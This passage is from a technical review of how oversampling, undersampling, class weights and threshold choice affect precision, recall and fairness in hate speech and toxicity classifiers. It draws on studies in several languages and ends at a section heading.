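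The rule is rough. The best ratio for oversampling ranged from 27% of the original ratio on the election tweets to 77% on the sexist tweets. For undersampling, it ranged from 26% to 89%. The Davidson tweets are an exception to the refinement about size, because both methods did best at a ratio of 5, below the halfway point of 6.7. The researchers also derived the rule from the same eight datasets that illustrate it, so it still needs testing on new ones.

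There are good reasons not to balance the classes fully, though. On the large or very imbalanced datasets, heavier copying raised scores on the training data but lowered them on the validation data, a sign that BERT was memorising the copies. On the two smallest datasets, both scores rose. A method that combined copying with deletion and always balanced the classes fully had the lowest average, 73.7. If the threshold explanation is right, F1 should also peak before the classes are equal.

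Setting a class weight too high can lower F1 on both classes. On the election tweets, a weight of 0.9 for the hateful or offensive class gave that class a validation F1 of 66.7. Raising the weight to 0.99 reduced its F1 to 34.3 and reduced the harmless class's F1 from 95.6 to 30.7. Averages like these would result if two of the three runs flagged every tweet and the third worked normally.

The paper's threshold-moving method had an average macro F1 of 73.8, slightly below the score with no correction, and improved results on only three datasets. But the comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned the resampling ratio and deliberately didn't tune threshold moving. Their method divides the predicted probabilities by the class shares, which corrects for the whole imbalance, while the best resampling ratios corrected for only part of it. With two classes, resampling to half the original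 imbalance ratio is equivalent to using a threshold of one third. The researchers didn't test that threshold or any threshold chosen on validation data.

### Copying 25 threats, or generating new ones

Juuti and colleagues report precision and recall separately, for a much more extreme shortage of threats. They used several methods to expand their 25 threats to 500, and trained four classifiers on each version. The classifiers were a logistic regression on short strings of characters, another on words, a convolutional network, and BERT. They tested each one on 211 threats and 63,767 other comments, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Each cell gives precision, then recall, at a threshold of 0.5.

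| Training threats | Character model | Word model | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, no oversampling | 0.68 / 0.03 | 0.43 / 0.04 | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Copies | 0.67 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.36 |
| Simple word edits | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| Harmless sentence added | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.52 |
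| Word parts replaced | 0.56 / 0.22 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| GPT-2 texts | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.15 / 0.62 |
| Mix of the last three | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.65 |
| 478 real threats | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

The simple word edits combine synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion. "Word parts replaced" means that a program replaced fragments of words with others that had similar embeddings.

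BERT flagged no threats until the threat examples were copied, after which it caught 36% of threats with a precision of 0.49. Copying did not help the word model or the convolutional network, which also works with whole words. Both probably learned to recognize threats by the particular words in the examples, and copies only put more weight on those words. BERT had already learned some related wording in pretraining, so it can get more out of 25 examples.

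GPT-2 added vocabulary that the word-based classifiers needed. Juuti and colleagues counted how many words from a list of offensive terms appeared in the data before and after adding the new texts. The GPT-2 texts increased this number by 260%, compared with 84% for the next best method. Recall rose for all four classifiers, but BERT's precision fell to 0.15. This may be partly because a human might not label some of the GPT-2 texts as threats.

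Training GPT-2 for ten passes through the threats instead of one raised the character model's precision from 0.38 to 0.51 and lowered its recall from 0.34 to 0.28. Macro F1 was 0.68 in both cases.

Similar F1 scores can also make synthetic data look like a full substitute for real threats. The convolutional network had a macro F1 of 0.69 with the mixed data, close to the 0.71 it reached with all 478 real threats. But with the mixed data it would catch about 110 of the 211 test threats and raise 244 false alarms, compared with 70 threats and 46 false alarms when trained on the real ones.

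ROC-AUC helps to show whether a gain in recall comes from better ranking or from a lower effective threshold. The character model's ROC-AUC was 0.973 without oversampling, 0.972 with copied examples and 0.969 with GPT-2 texts. Since the ranking did not improve, the rise in recall from 0.03 to 0.33 came almost entirely from higher scores, and a lower threshold should have achieved much the same. For the convolutional network, copying made the ranking considerably worse, reducing ROC-AUC from 0.922 to 0.792.

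BERT, by contrast, ranked threats much better with oversampling. Without it, BERT flagged no threats, and its ROC-AUC was 0.816, so it placed most threats above most other comments but far less reliably than the much simpler character model. Copying raised the figure to 0.898, adding a harmless sentence raised it to 0.956, and the mixed data raised it to 0.977. Moving the threshold can't produce these gains, and longer training doesn't explain them either, because the copies added only 475 texts to nearly 8,000. Oversampling helped BERT learn to recognize threats from so few examples.

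The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 75 examples of identity hate. Copying raised BERT's recall from 0.06 to 0.50, with a precision of 0.52, close to the 0.62 and 0.55 it reached with all 1,405 examples. GPT-2 texts raised recall further, to 0.59, but cut precision to 0.22. For the convolutional network, copying lowered precision from 0.52 to 0.27 and recall from 0.11 to 0.07.

### Changing the ratio in English, German and Indonesian

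Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) varied the class ratio in their training data, using the English Stormfront sentences and a set of German tweets. They trained several networks, including multilingual BERT, which is pretrained on 104 languages.

| Training data for multilingual BERT | Ratio | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no resampling | 7 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
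| English, undersampled | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| English, undersampled | 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| German, harmless tweets copied | 7 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| German, undersampled | 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| German, undersampled | 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| German, hateful tweets copied | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

In the German rows, precision drops and recall rises as the ratio falls from 7:1 to 1:1, while F1 hardly changes below 2:1. At 1:1, copying gave slightly better precision and slightly worse recall than deletion. In English, deleting sentences until the classes were equal gave lower precision and recall than stopping at 2:1, probably because it left only 1,281 of the original 9,018 harmless sentences. The table omits the English oversampled set because its F1 of 0.98 suggests that copies leaked between the training and test data.

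The German results also lack an untreated baseline. The original data had about four harmless tweets per hateful one, but the researchers never trained on it in that form, and they created the 7 to 1 version by copying harmless tweets. The published German scores for multilingual BERT also match a test set with 1,202 positive tweets, which is the number of all offensive tweets, rather than the 773 hateful ones the paper describes. The trade-off between the two kinds of error still holds, but the scores may describe offensive language in general.

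The other networks behaved less predictably. On the German data with a ratio of 7, a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network, flagged nearly everything, with a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.20. When copying brought the ratio to 1, its recall was only 0.34, although a lower ratio should raise recall. The researchers also tuned class weights for these networks, and a weight can cancel or reverse the effect of a ratio.

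An Indonesian experiment better isolates the effect of how severe the class imbalance is. Faza, Sibaroni and Prasetyowati (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Handling Imbalanced Data in Indonesian Hate Speech Detection*, trained a BiLSTM on 14,171 social media comments, of which 5,934 were hate speech. They then removed hate speech at random until it was 30%, and finally 10%, of the size of the harmless class. They used five-fold cross-validation and resampled only the training folds. They report recall and F1, and the precision figures below are approximations derived from these.

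| Hate speech as a share of the harmless class | Method | Precision (calculated) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (original) | None | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 72% (original) | Copying | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 72% (original) | SMOTE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 30% | None | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 30% | Copying | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 30% | SMOTE | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 10% | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
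| 10% | Copying | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 10% | SMOTE | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

On the original data, resampling made no difference to F1. At 10%, copying hate speech examples tripled recall and halved precision. F1 rose by ten points because the model trained without resampling had missed four fifths of the hate speech. A model with such low recall could also improve a lot with a lower classification threshold, but the researchers didn't try one.

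SMOTE did worse than copying on both measures at 30% and 10%. Faza and colleagues suggest that having so few real examples makes it hard for SMOTE to create good ones. Another likely cause is the network's input, which is a sequence of numbers that each stand for a word. If SMOTE interpolated between these numbers, the results stand for unrelated words. For example, the average of word 200 and word 600 is word 400, which may have nothing to do with either.

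SMOTE is easier to justify when every feature is a meaningful quantity. Mansourifar, Alsagheer and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection*, described each tweet by a few scores between 0 and 1 from Perspective, a Jigsaw and Google service that rates texts for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. They balanced the Davidson tweets with SMOTE, trained six kinds of classifier and tested them on TweetBLM, a separate set of 9,165 tweets. Recall and F1 rose for all six classifiers, but precision rose only for the decision tree, the random forest and the support vector machine. They show the results in a chart without exact figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

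The choice of test data may have favoured SMOTE. About 34% of the tweets in TweetBLM are hateful, compared with 6% of the Davidson tweets. If the researchers counted only hate speech as positive in the training data, the untreated classifiers were trained on a much smaller share of hate than the test set contained, and balancing would have brought the two proportions closer. On a platform where hate is rarer than in the training data, balancing would widen the gap.

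### Newer and larger language models

More recent tests suggest that fine-tuned language models gain little from resampling when they have thousands of examples. Mandravickaitė, Rimkienė and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection Models for Lithuanian Language*, used 27,358 comments, of which 56% were neutral, 29% offensive and 15% hate speech. They report only accuracy and weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

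| Model | Weighted F1, no resampling | Copying | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitLat BERT | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Electra | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| BiLSTM | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Oversampling by copying comments changed the weighted F1 of the three pretrained models by at most 0.01, while undersampling, which discarded more than half of the comments, lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Either method raised the support vector machine's score by 0.06. However, weighted F1 is a poor measure of performance on the rare category because neutral comments account for more than half of the average. Recall on hate speech could have risen considerably without changing the score much.

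In their abstract, Mandravickaitė and colleagues credit oversampling with a weighted F1 of 0.85 for multilingual BERT, but the run that produced this score also used comments rewritten with a lexicon. They don't make clear whether they split the data before rewriting, so leakage could have contributed. They also fine-tuned two larger models, from the Llama and Gemma families, but only on the original data.

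Nge and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters in March 2026. They combined SMOTE with class weights and trained each model with a single seed. Macro F1 for the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, barely changed on the Gab and Reddit posts (0.912 to 0.909) or on the merged data (0.863 to 0.867), but it fell from 0.815 to 0.785 on the Stormfront sentences.

Their tables give accuracy, macro F1 and ROC-AUC, but not precision or recall. With two classes and a test set of known size, accuracy and macro F1 can be used to estimate the number of correct and incorrect predictions in each class. A tenth of the Stormfront data contains about 120 hateful sentences and 974 others.

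| Model | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Hate caught before | Hate caught after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.815 | 0.785 | 75 | 80 | 29 | 57 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.733 | 0.735 | 52 | 92 | 29 | 122 |
| RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.776 | 73 | 66 | 29 | 35 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.802 | 0.821 | 78 | 79 | 44 | 33 |
| DistilBERT | 0.772 | 0.766 | 62 | 58 | 28 | 23 |

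Gemma-7B's recall rose from about 0.43 to 0.77 and its precision fell from 0.64 to 0.43, but its macro F1 showed no effect. The three smaller models showed no consistent pattern, and changes of a few sentences in a single run could easily be chance. RoBERTa caught less hate after the treatment even though its ROC-AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.932, which suggests that a different threshold could have raised its recall instead.

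The results on implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open attacks, need more caution. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 48% with SMOTE, and Nge and colleagues suggest that the synthetic samples added noise. But DistilBERT was already worse than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.400 before SMOTE and 0.336 after, so it tended to score hateful tweets below harmless ones. By the paper's counts, 24% of these tweets are hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be 76% accurate. A model shouldn't rank new tweets worse than chance if its training tweets came from the same source. A fault in the data or its handling may therefore be the cause, which makes the drop weak evidence against SMOTE.

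On the same tweets, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 69.5%, but its macro F1 rose from 0.483 to 0.566. The untreated model was more accurate because it flagged almost no tweets. Based on the implied counts, recall rose from about 6% to 31%, while precision fell from roughly 45% to 35%.

### The price of each extra catch, and the choice of method

Error counts make the experiments easier to compare than F1 scores do. The figures below are approximate because most come from rounded or averaged scores.

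| Experiment | Change in training | Abusive share of test data | Extra abuse caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, BERT | None to copying | 0.3% | 76 | 79 | 1.0 |
| Threats, BERT | Copying to GPT-2 texts | 0.3% | 55 | 660 | 12 |
| German tweets, multilingual BERT | Ratio of 7 to ratio of 1 by copying | 34% | 189 | 219 | 1.2 |
| Implicit hate, gpt-oss-20b | None to SMOTE and weights | 24% | 206 | 418 | 2.0 |
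| Stormfront, Gemma-7B | None to SMOTE and weights | 11% | 40 | 93 | 2.3 |
| Indonesian comments, BiLSTM | None to copying | 9% | 334 | 1,134 | 3.4 |

As in the worked example with 100,000 posts, the first abusive posts caught bring few false alarms and later ones bring more, especially when abuse is rare in the test data. The 12 false alarms per extra threat in the second row may be acceptable for a queue that humans review, since a missed threat can have serious consequences. They would be hard to justify for automatic removal. F1 isn't enough to make this choice, because it doesn't measure the harm each error does.

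Copying the abusive examples is the best-supported first choice for a pretrained model that has only a few dozen of them. The evidence comes from one study, but it covers two categories and many repetitions, and copying greatly improved BERT's ranking. Classifiers that work with whole words instead need added examples with new wording, from real posts if possible and otherwise from a generator whose output someone checks.

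With hundreds or thousands of abusive examples and a moderate imbalance, the case for resampling is weak. Copying abusive examples until the imbalance is about half the original ratio is unlikely to do much harm, and may add half a point of macro F1. Undersampling is riskier on small datasets, although it saves training time and did well on two large datasets with several classes. There is little evidence for using SMOTE on text. It did worse than copying in the Indonesian experiment wherever the imbalance was substantial, and the 2026 tests did not separate its effect from that of class weights.

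Stronger correction raised recall and lowered precision fairly consistently across languages and models, with exceptions among small networks and single runs. There is much less evidence that resampling makes a better classifier. None of these seven studies compared resampling with an untreated model whose threshold had been tuned on validation data. The most useful next experiment would set both models to the same recall, for example 0.60, and compare their false positives.

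## Which harmless posts are flagged and which abuse is still missed

After resampling, both the extra false alarms and the abuse that a classifier still misses follow patterns. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it may be flagged as soon as the training classes become more even, while a comment about the weather stays unflagged at almost any training ratio.

### Why new false alarms look like abuse

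Once the classes are balanced, a single word strongly associated with abuse is often enough to get a post flagged. If a slur is 40 times as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones, a post containing it scores above 0.5 unless the rest of its text is more than 40 times as common in harmless posts as in abusive ones. Words such as "he shouted" before a quoted slur are evidence that the post is harmless, but they are rarely strong enough to outweigh the slur.

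*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 3,728 short test cases that show which harmless posts a hate speech classifier gets wrong. The researchers fine-tuned one BERT model on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets, treating everything except hate speech as non-hateful. Both models used class weights that favoured the rare hateful class, which changes the loss in the same way as copying hateful examples. The table gives the share of harmless cases that these models and Perspective flagged.

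| Harmless test cases | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity without hate | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Praise for a group | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% |

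Profanity caused almost no false alarms, probably because the BERT models were trained on so many harmless examples of it. The training portion of the Davidson tweets contains about 15,000 that are offensive but not hateful. A toxicity classifier whose training data contains swearing mainly in toxic comments is at risk of flagging swearing among friends. The two BERT models share an architecture, so the large difference in their results on neutral mentions of a group presumably comes from their training tweets.

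These results cover only weighted models, so they can't show how many of the false alarms the weights caused. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, also raised false alarms, flagging 81% of the reclaimed slurs but only 9% of the hateful cases.

Recent language models do much better, with no resampling. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them on the HateCheck cases using only a prompt. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases classified correctly, was at least 0.953 for every model. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 counter-speech cases, which quote hate to condemn it.

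### What a random cut removes

Undersampling also deletes hard negatives, and Civil Comments is large enough to show how many. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) counts the comments in that dataset that contain at least one of 50 identity terms, such as names of religions or sexual orientations. The first two rows below come from those counts, and the others show what would remain after balancing the classes in two different ways.

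| Comments | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, with an identity term | 29,509 | 218,072 | 11.9% |
| All data, without one | 114,825 | 1,442,468 | 7.4% |
| Random cut, with an identity term | 29,509 | 18,955 | 60.9% |
| Random cut, without one | 114,825 | 125,379 | 47.8% |
| Planned cut, with an identity term | 29,509 | 29,509 | 50.0% |
| Planned cut, without one | 114,825 | 114,825 | 50.0% |

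Randomly removing harmless comments to balance the classes leaves a training set in which most comments with an identity term are toxic. Copying toxic comments until the classes are equal would produce the same percentages, but the model could still learn from all 218,072 harmless comments with identity terms. Random removal leaves about 19,000 of them. A term that appears in 200 harmless comments would remain in only about 17, too few to cover the ordinary ways people use it.

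A random cut can also create false clues. Zhang and Luo measured how distinctive a tweet's vocabulary is with a uniqueness score:

u = different words in the tweet that occur in no other class ÷ different words in the tweet

The Davidson data has about 16 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one. A word that is equally common in both groups might appear in one hateful tweet and 16 non-hateful ones. If a developer deletes non-hateful tweets at random until the classes are equal, there is a 36% chance that none of those 16 survive. The word then looks unique to hate speech, although it is unrelated.

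The planned cut in the table keeps the same total number of harmless comments but includes more that contain identity terms, so the terms no longer predict toxicity. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) provide some evidence that the choice of comments matters. They trained a small neural network on Civil Comments and removed harmless comments in steps. The gap in false positive rates between identity comments and others widened slightly when they removed harmless comments that mention an identity, and narrowed slightly when they removed harmless comments that don't.

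A developer can also remove only some of the excess harmless texts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a classifier that scores several kinds of toxicity separately. Its training data had equal numbers of completely harmless texts and texts with any toxicity, because matching the rarest kind of toxicity would have made the data unlike the real collection. As a result, 93.4% of the training texts still scored zero for racial discrimination. Many of these contain another kind of toxicity, so they can serve as hard negatives for racial discrimination.

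### Offensive tweets labelled as hate speech

Some posts wrongly flagged as hate speech are abusive in another way. When Zhang and colleagues oversampled the Davidson tweets, F1 rose three points for hate speech and fell only half a point for offensive language. But half a point can mean many tweets because the offensive class is so large. A test set with a fifth of the data would contain about 3,838 offensive tweets and 286 hateful ones.

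The F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how many tweets changed labels. F1 equals twice the number of correct labels, divided by the sum of the class's true size and the number of tweets the model assigns to it. Assume that precision equalled recall for each class before oversampling, and that tweets moved only from the offensive label to the hate speech label. If h is the number of hateful tweets newly recognised and o the number of offensive tweets newly mislabelled, the F1 scores after oversampling are:

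0.4364 = 2(116 + h) ÷ (572 + h + o)

0.9396 = 2(3,628 − o) ÷ (7,676 − h − o)

The solution is about 31 more hateful tweets found and 69 offensive tweets mislabeled, or more than two mislabeled for each additional hateful tweet found. Recall for hate speech would rise from 0.40 to 0.51. Starting from a lower recall of 0.35 gives almost the same counts. The 69 tweets are only 1.8% of the offensive class, but at that rate, a platform with a million offensive tweets would mislabel 18,000.

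This confusion does little harm if the platform hides both kinds of tweet. It matters more if hate speech leads to a suspended account but offensive language only to a warning.

Lexicon replacement raised F1 for hate speech slightly more than copying did, to 44.1, and left F1 for offensive language almost unchanged. The same calculation gives about 20 newly recognised hateful tweets and 20 mislabelled offensive ones. Three training runs are too few to show that lexicon replacement causes less confusion than copying.

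### Implicit abuse and new wording

Copying a hateful tweet adds no new wording, so its uniqueness score stays the same however many copies a developer makes. This is consistent with Zhang and Luo's doubt that resampling can easily solve the problem. They argue that hate speech is hard to detect because it has little vocabulary of its own.

In HateCheck, weighted BERT models still missed some kinds of hate much more often than others. The model trained on Davidson tweets missed 13% of direct threats, 29% of implicit derogation, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo, and 56% of hateful cases with spaces between the letters of a word, as in "k i l l". The Founta model missed 24%, 39% and 62%, respectively. A program could easily add spaced spellings to the training data.

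Implicit abuse is harder to generate than explicit abuse, and real examples are scarce. *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) attributes missed veiled abuse partly to its small share of the toxic training examples. Copying toxic examples at random leaves that share about the same, so if 5% of the examples are veiled, about 5% of the copies are too. The paper proposes starting with a few known veiled examples, finding the training texts that most influence the model's decisions on them, and having people recheck those texts.

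A lower effective threshold catches more implicit hate, but it also flags many more harmless posts if the model ranks implicit hate poorly. In the implicit-hate experiment by Nge and colleagues, SMOTE with class weights lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 72.8% to 59.6% and raised its macro F1 from 0.490 to 0.540. In a test set of about 3,400 tweets, that works out to about 422 hateful tweets caught instead of 77, and about 980 false alarms instead of 190. Only 30% of the newly flagged tweets were hateful, compared with 24% of the whole dataset. ROC-AUC stayed at about 0.59, so the model hardly got better at telling implicit hate from other tweets. The doubts about how the researchers handled this dataset also apply to these results.

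### When one author wrote most of the examples

Oversampling by copying posts also repeats the habits of the people who wrote them. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, Arango and colleagues found that eight users had written all the racist tweets and that one of them had written 96%. Another user had written 44% of the sexist tweets. A program that only recognised these two users, and labelled the first one's tweets racist and the second one's sexist, would have a macro F1 of about 0.84.

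Tripling the hateful tweets by copying them raises the main racist author's share of the whole training set from about 12% to 21%, while that person's share of the racist class stays at 96%. The model can then reduce its loss by learning the author's favourite topics, hashtags and spellings. With an ordinary random split, this can also raise the test score, even if the developer copies tweets only after splitting, because different tweets by the same person appear in both the training and test sets.

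Arango and colleagues split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. They tested two earlier methods on three such splits, with tweets labelled as hateful or not.

| Method | Precision, hateful | Recall, hateful | F1, hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Macro F1 had been 0.73 and 0.80 with tweets split at random and the leaks corrected. Those scores covered three classes, so the comparison is approximate, but recall this low means the models missed most hate by unfamiliar authors. Every training set had to include at least 85% of each class, so the two most prolific authors were always in it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of copying from the effect of having so few authors.

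One remedy is to limit how many posts each author contributes. Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data. They then compared models trained on the old and new data, using 9,000 test tweets from another collection, of which 42% were hateful. With the new training data, the recall of Agrawal and Awekar's network on hateful tweets rose from 0.13 to 0.87, and its F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.62.

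The researchers present this as better generalisation, but the share of harmless tweets that the network flagged also rose, from 6.5% to 67.5%. A program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59 on this test set. Macro F1 rose less, from 0.47 to 0.54. The cap on authors is only one possible reason for the change, because the new training data also had 1.4 harmless tweets per hateful one instead of 2.1, and many of the hateful tweets came from a different source.

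### Errors that differ by group

A model can treat an identity term as a sign of abuse because people so often use the term in abusive comments. *SS-BERT* (2021) explains that Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found in 2018 that identity terms were much more common in toxic comments than in others, so they added harmless examples containing those terms until the proportions were similar. Reichert and colleagues note that Jigsaw took these examples from Wikipedia articles, assuming the text was not toxic.

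This form of oversampling adds to the majority class, so it makes the overall imbalance slightly worse, but it lowers the share of toxic comments among those with an identity term. In Civil Comments, bringing that share down to the level of other comments would take about 153,000 more harmless comments with identity terms. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) criticises the cost of collecting extra data and proposes weighting existing examples instead. In Civil Comments, a weight of 1.7 on each harmless comment with an identity term would produce the same balance, but the classifier would not see the terms in any new contexts.

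Borkan and colleagues compared an early version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one built using Dixon's techniques. They tested both on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic. The early model gave high scores to many harmless sentences with words such as "gay" and "homosexual". The later model had less of this bias but still had some.

Reichert and colleagues tried to fix the class imbalance and the identity imbalance together. They built a training set of 200,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, with an identity mentioned in half of each. Some of the comments were paraphrases of sentences they had written themselves. They tested the models on comments in the original proportions. The table gives the false positive rates.

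| Model | Identity comments, before | Identity comments, after | Other comments, before | Other comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Two-layer network | 3% | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| Three-layer network | 2% | 14% | 1% | 9% |
| LSTM | 4% | 24% | 2% | 20% |

The researchers conclude that rebalancing reduced bias because the ratio between the two false positive rates fell. For the two-layer network, the ratio fell from 3 to about 1.8, but the difference between the rates grew from 2 percentage points to 5. After rebalancing, the network would flag 11,000 of every 100,000 harmless comments that mention an identity, up from 3,000. Lowering the threshold would also tend to shrink the ratio, since both rates approach 100% as the threshold falls. Comparing the models at the same overall false positive rate would show whether rebalancing did more than a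 lower threshold would.

The paper also reports that ROC-AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. However, its error rates suggest that the researchers calculated ROC-AUC from yes-or-no decisions rather than scores. ROC-AUC calculated that way depends on the threshold, so the rise is weak evidence that the classifier ranks posts better.

**Dialect.** Few results from 2025 or 2026 show false positive rates by dialect or identity after resampling. The closest is *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), which Iftimie and Zinn wrote in December 2020. They used a program to estimate whether each Founta tweet was in African American English or in English more typical of white users. They deleted tweets of the second kind until both dialects were equally common, then trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

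The model wrongly put 8.9% of African American English tweets from other classes in the "abusive" class, compared with 4.5% for the other dialect. A second training set also gave both dialects the same mix of labels. With that set, the gap for the abusive class widened to 10.7% against 4.9%. The gap for the hateful class reversed, as the rate for African American English fell from 2.7% to 1.5% and the rate for the other dialect rose from 0.8% to 2.3%. Both training sets were undersampled, so the comparison can't show how a model trained on all the tweets would have behaved.

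Training the model to hide dialect from a second classifier helped somewhat with the second training set. One version of this method brought the two dialects' false-alarm rates for the abusive class closer together, at 8.6% and 5.9%. About a third of that narrowing came from extra false alarms for the dialect that had fewer.

**Missed abuse against particular groups.** In the HateCheck tests, the model trained on Davidson tweets correctly classified only 35% of the cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for six other groups, although the sentences differed only in the group they named. If few of the hateful training tweets target women, copying hateful tweets at random wouldn't correct such a gap, because it keeps the mix of targets the same.

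A similar gap appears in some models that developers never trained on resampled hate speech data. In Wang and Song's tests, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The models often explained their decisions by saying the sentence expressed personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex did not reliably close the gap.

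### Error types by method

Measured entries come from experiments, while reasoned entries follow from how each method changes the training data.

| Type of error | Copying abusive posts | Randomly deleting harmless posts | Choosing or adding particular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs | More, because scores rise (reasoned) | More, with few such posts left to learn from (reasoned) | Fewer if the harmless class keeps enough of them (reasoned) |
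| Offensive tweets labelled as hate speech | More: F1 for offensive language fell by 0.6 points (measured) | More, because the cut removes mostly offensive tweets (reasoned) | Little change in F1 for offensive language with lexicon replacement (measured) |
| Missed abuse with new wording | Little help for models based on whole words (measured) | No new wording to learn from (reasoned) | Higher recall for threats with generated texts, often with lower precision (measured) |
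| Dependence on one author's style | Stronger, because copies repeat the author (reasoned) | Stronger, because the author's share of the data grows (reasoned) | Higher recall on new tweets after a cap and added data, but many more false alarms (measured) |
| More false alarms for posts that name a group | Larger difference in rates at moderate thresholds (reasoned) | Slightly larger gap when the cut removes harmless identity comments (measured) | Smaller ratio but larger difference with four equal groups (measured) |
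| More false alarms for African American English | Gap remains, because copies keep the link between dialect and label (reasoned) | Gap remains, because the cut ignores dialect (reasoned) | Gap for the abusive class remained with equal numbers of tweets per dialect (measured) |

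## Wrong labels that resampling multiplies or hides

Some of the errors counted so far come from label noise, meaning labels that are wrong under the labelling policy, rather than from the classifier. If annotators marked a harmless joke in the test data as hate speech, a classifier that correctly doesn't flag it loses recall. In the training data, the same mistake makes the model more likely to flag such jokes, and oversampling repeats the wrong label many times. Label noise therefore harms a rare category more than you would expect from its overall rate.

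### Mistakes, disagreements and majority votes

A label is a mistake if the policy clearly gives a different answer. In the pilot rounds for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman et al., 2021), crowd workers mistakenly marked many pornographic tweets as hateful until the researchers rewrote the guidelines. Careful people can also honestly disagree about how a policy applies to a post, for example on whether mocking a party's voters attacks a group. Better instructions prevent many mistakes but can't settle every disagreement.

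For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines of a German dataset relabelled 91 of its reader comments. Each person's labels differed from the originals in 16 to 26 cases, but all four agreed that the dataset was wrong in only 5. Each also found that 18 to 45 comments lacked the context needed to judge them. About 5% of the labels were therefore clear mistakes, and many more were open to argument.

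Raw agreement between annotators can hide how much they differ about abuse. *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) collects agreement figures for many hate speech datasets. For one set of Yahoo comments, annotators agreed 86.7% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement, as happens when most comments are harmless. For a set of Facebook comments with five annotators, kappa was 0.19.

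Most of this disagreement disappears when a dataset's makers reduce the votes to one label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) notes that people then largely accept that label as the truth. In the Civil Comments threads that Yue (2026) studied in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 66% of comments have four raters, so two toxic votes are enough to label them toxic. If 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, four raters picked at random will cast at least two toxic votes 52% of the time. The label is then close to a coin toss, but in the finished dataset it looks the same as a unanimous one.

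The voting rule also affects which comments are labelled toxic. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) counts a Wikipedia comment as toxic if it has more than two toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. A comment with three toxic votes, two healthy ones and five neutral ones is therefore toxic under this rule, but harmless under the Civil Comments rule.

### From a 2% error rate to a score of 0.42

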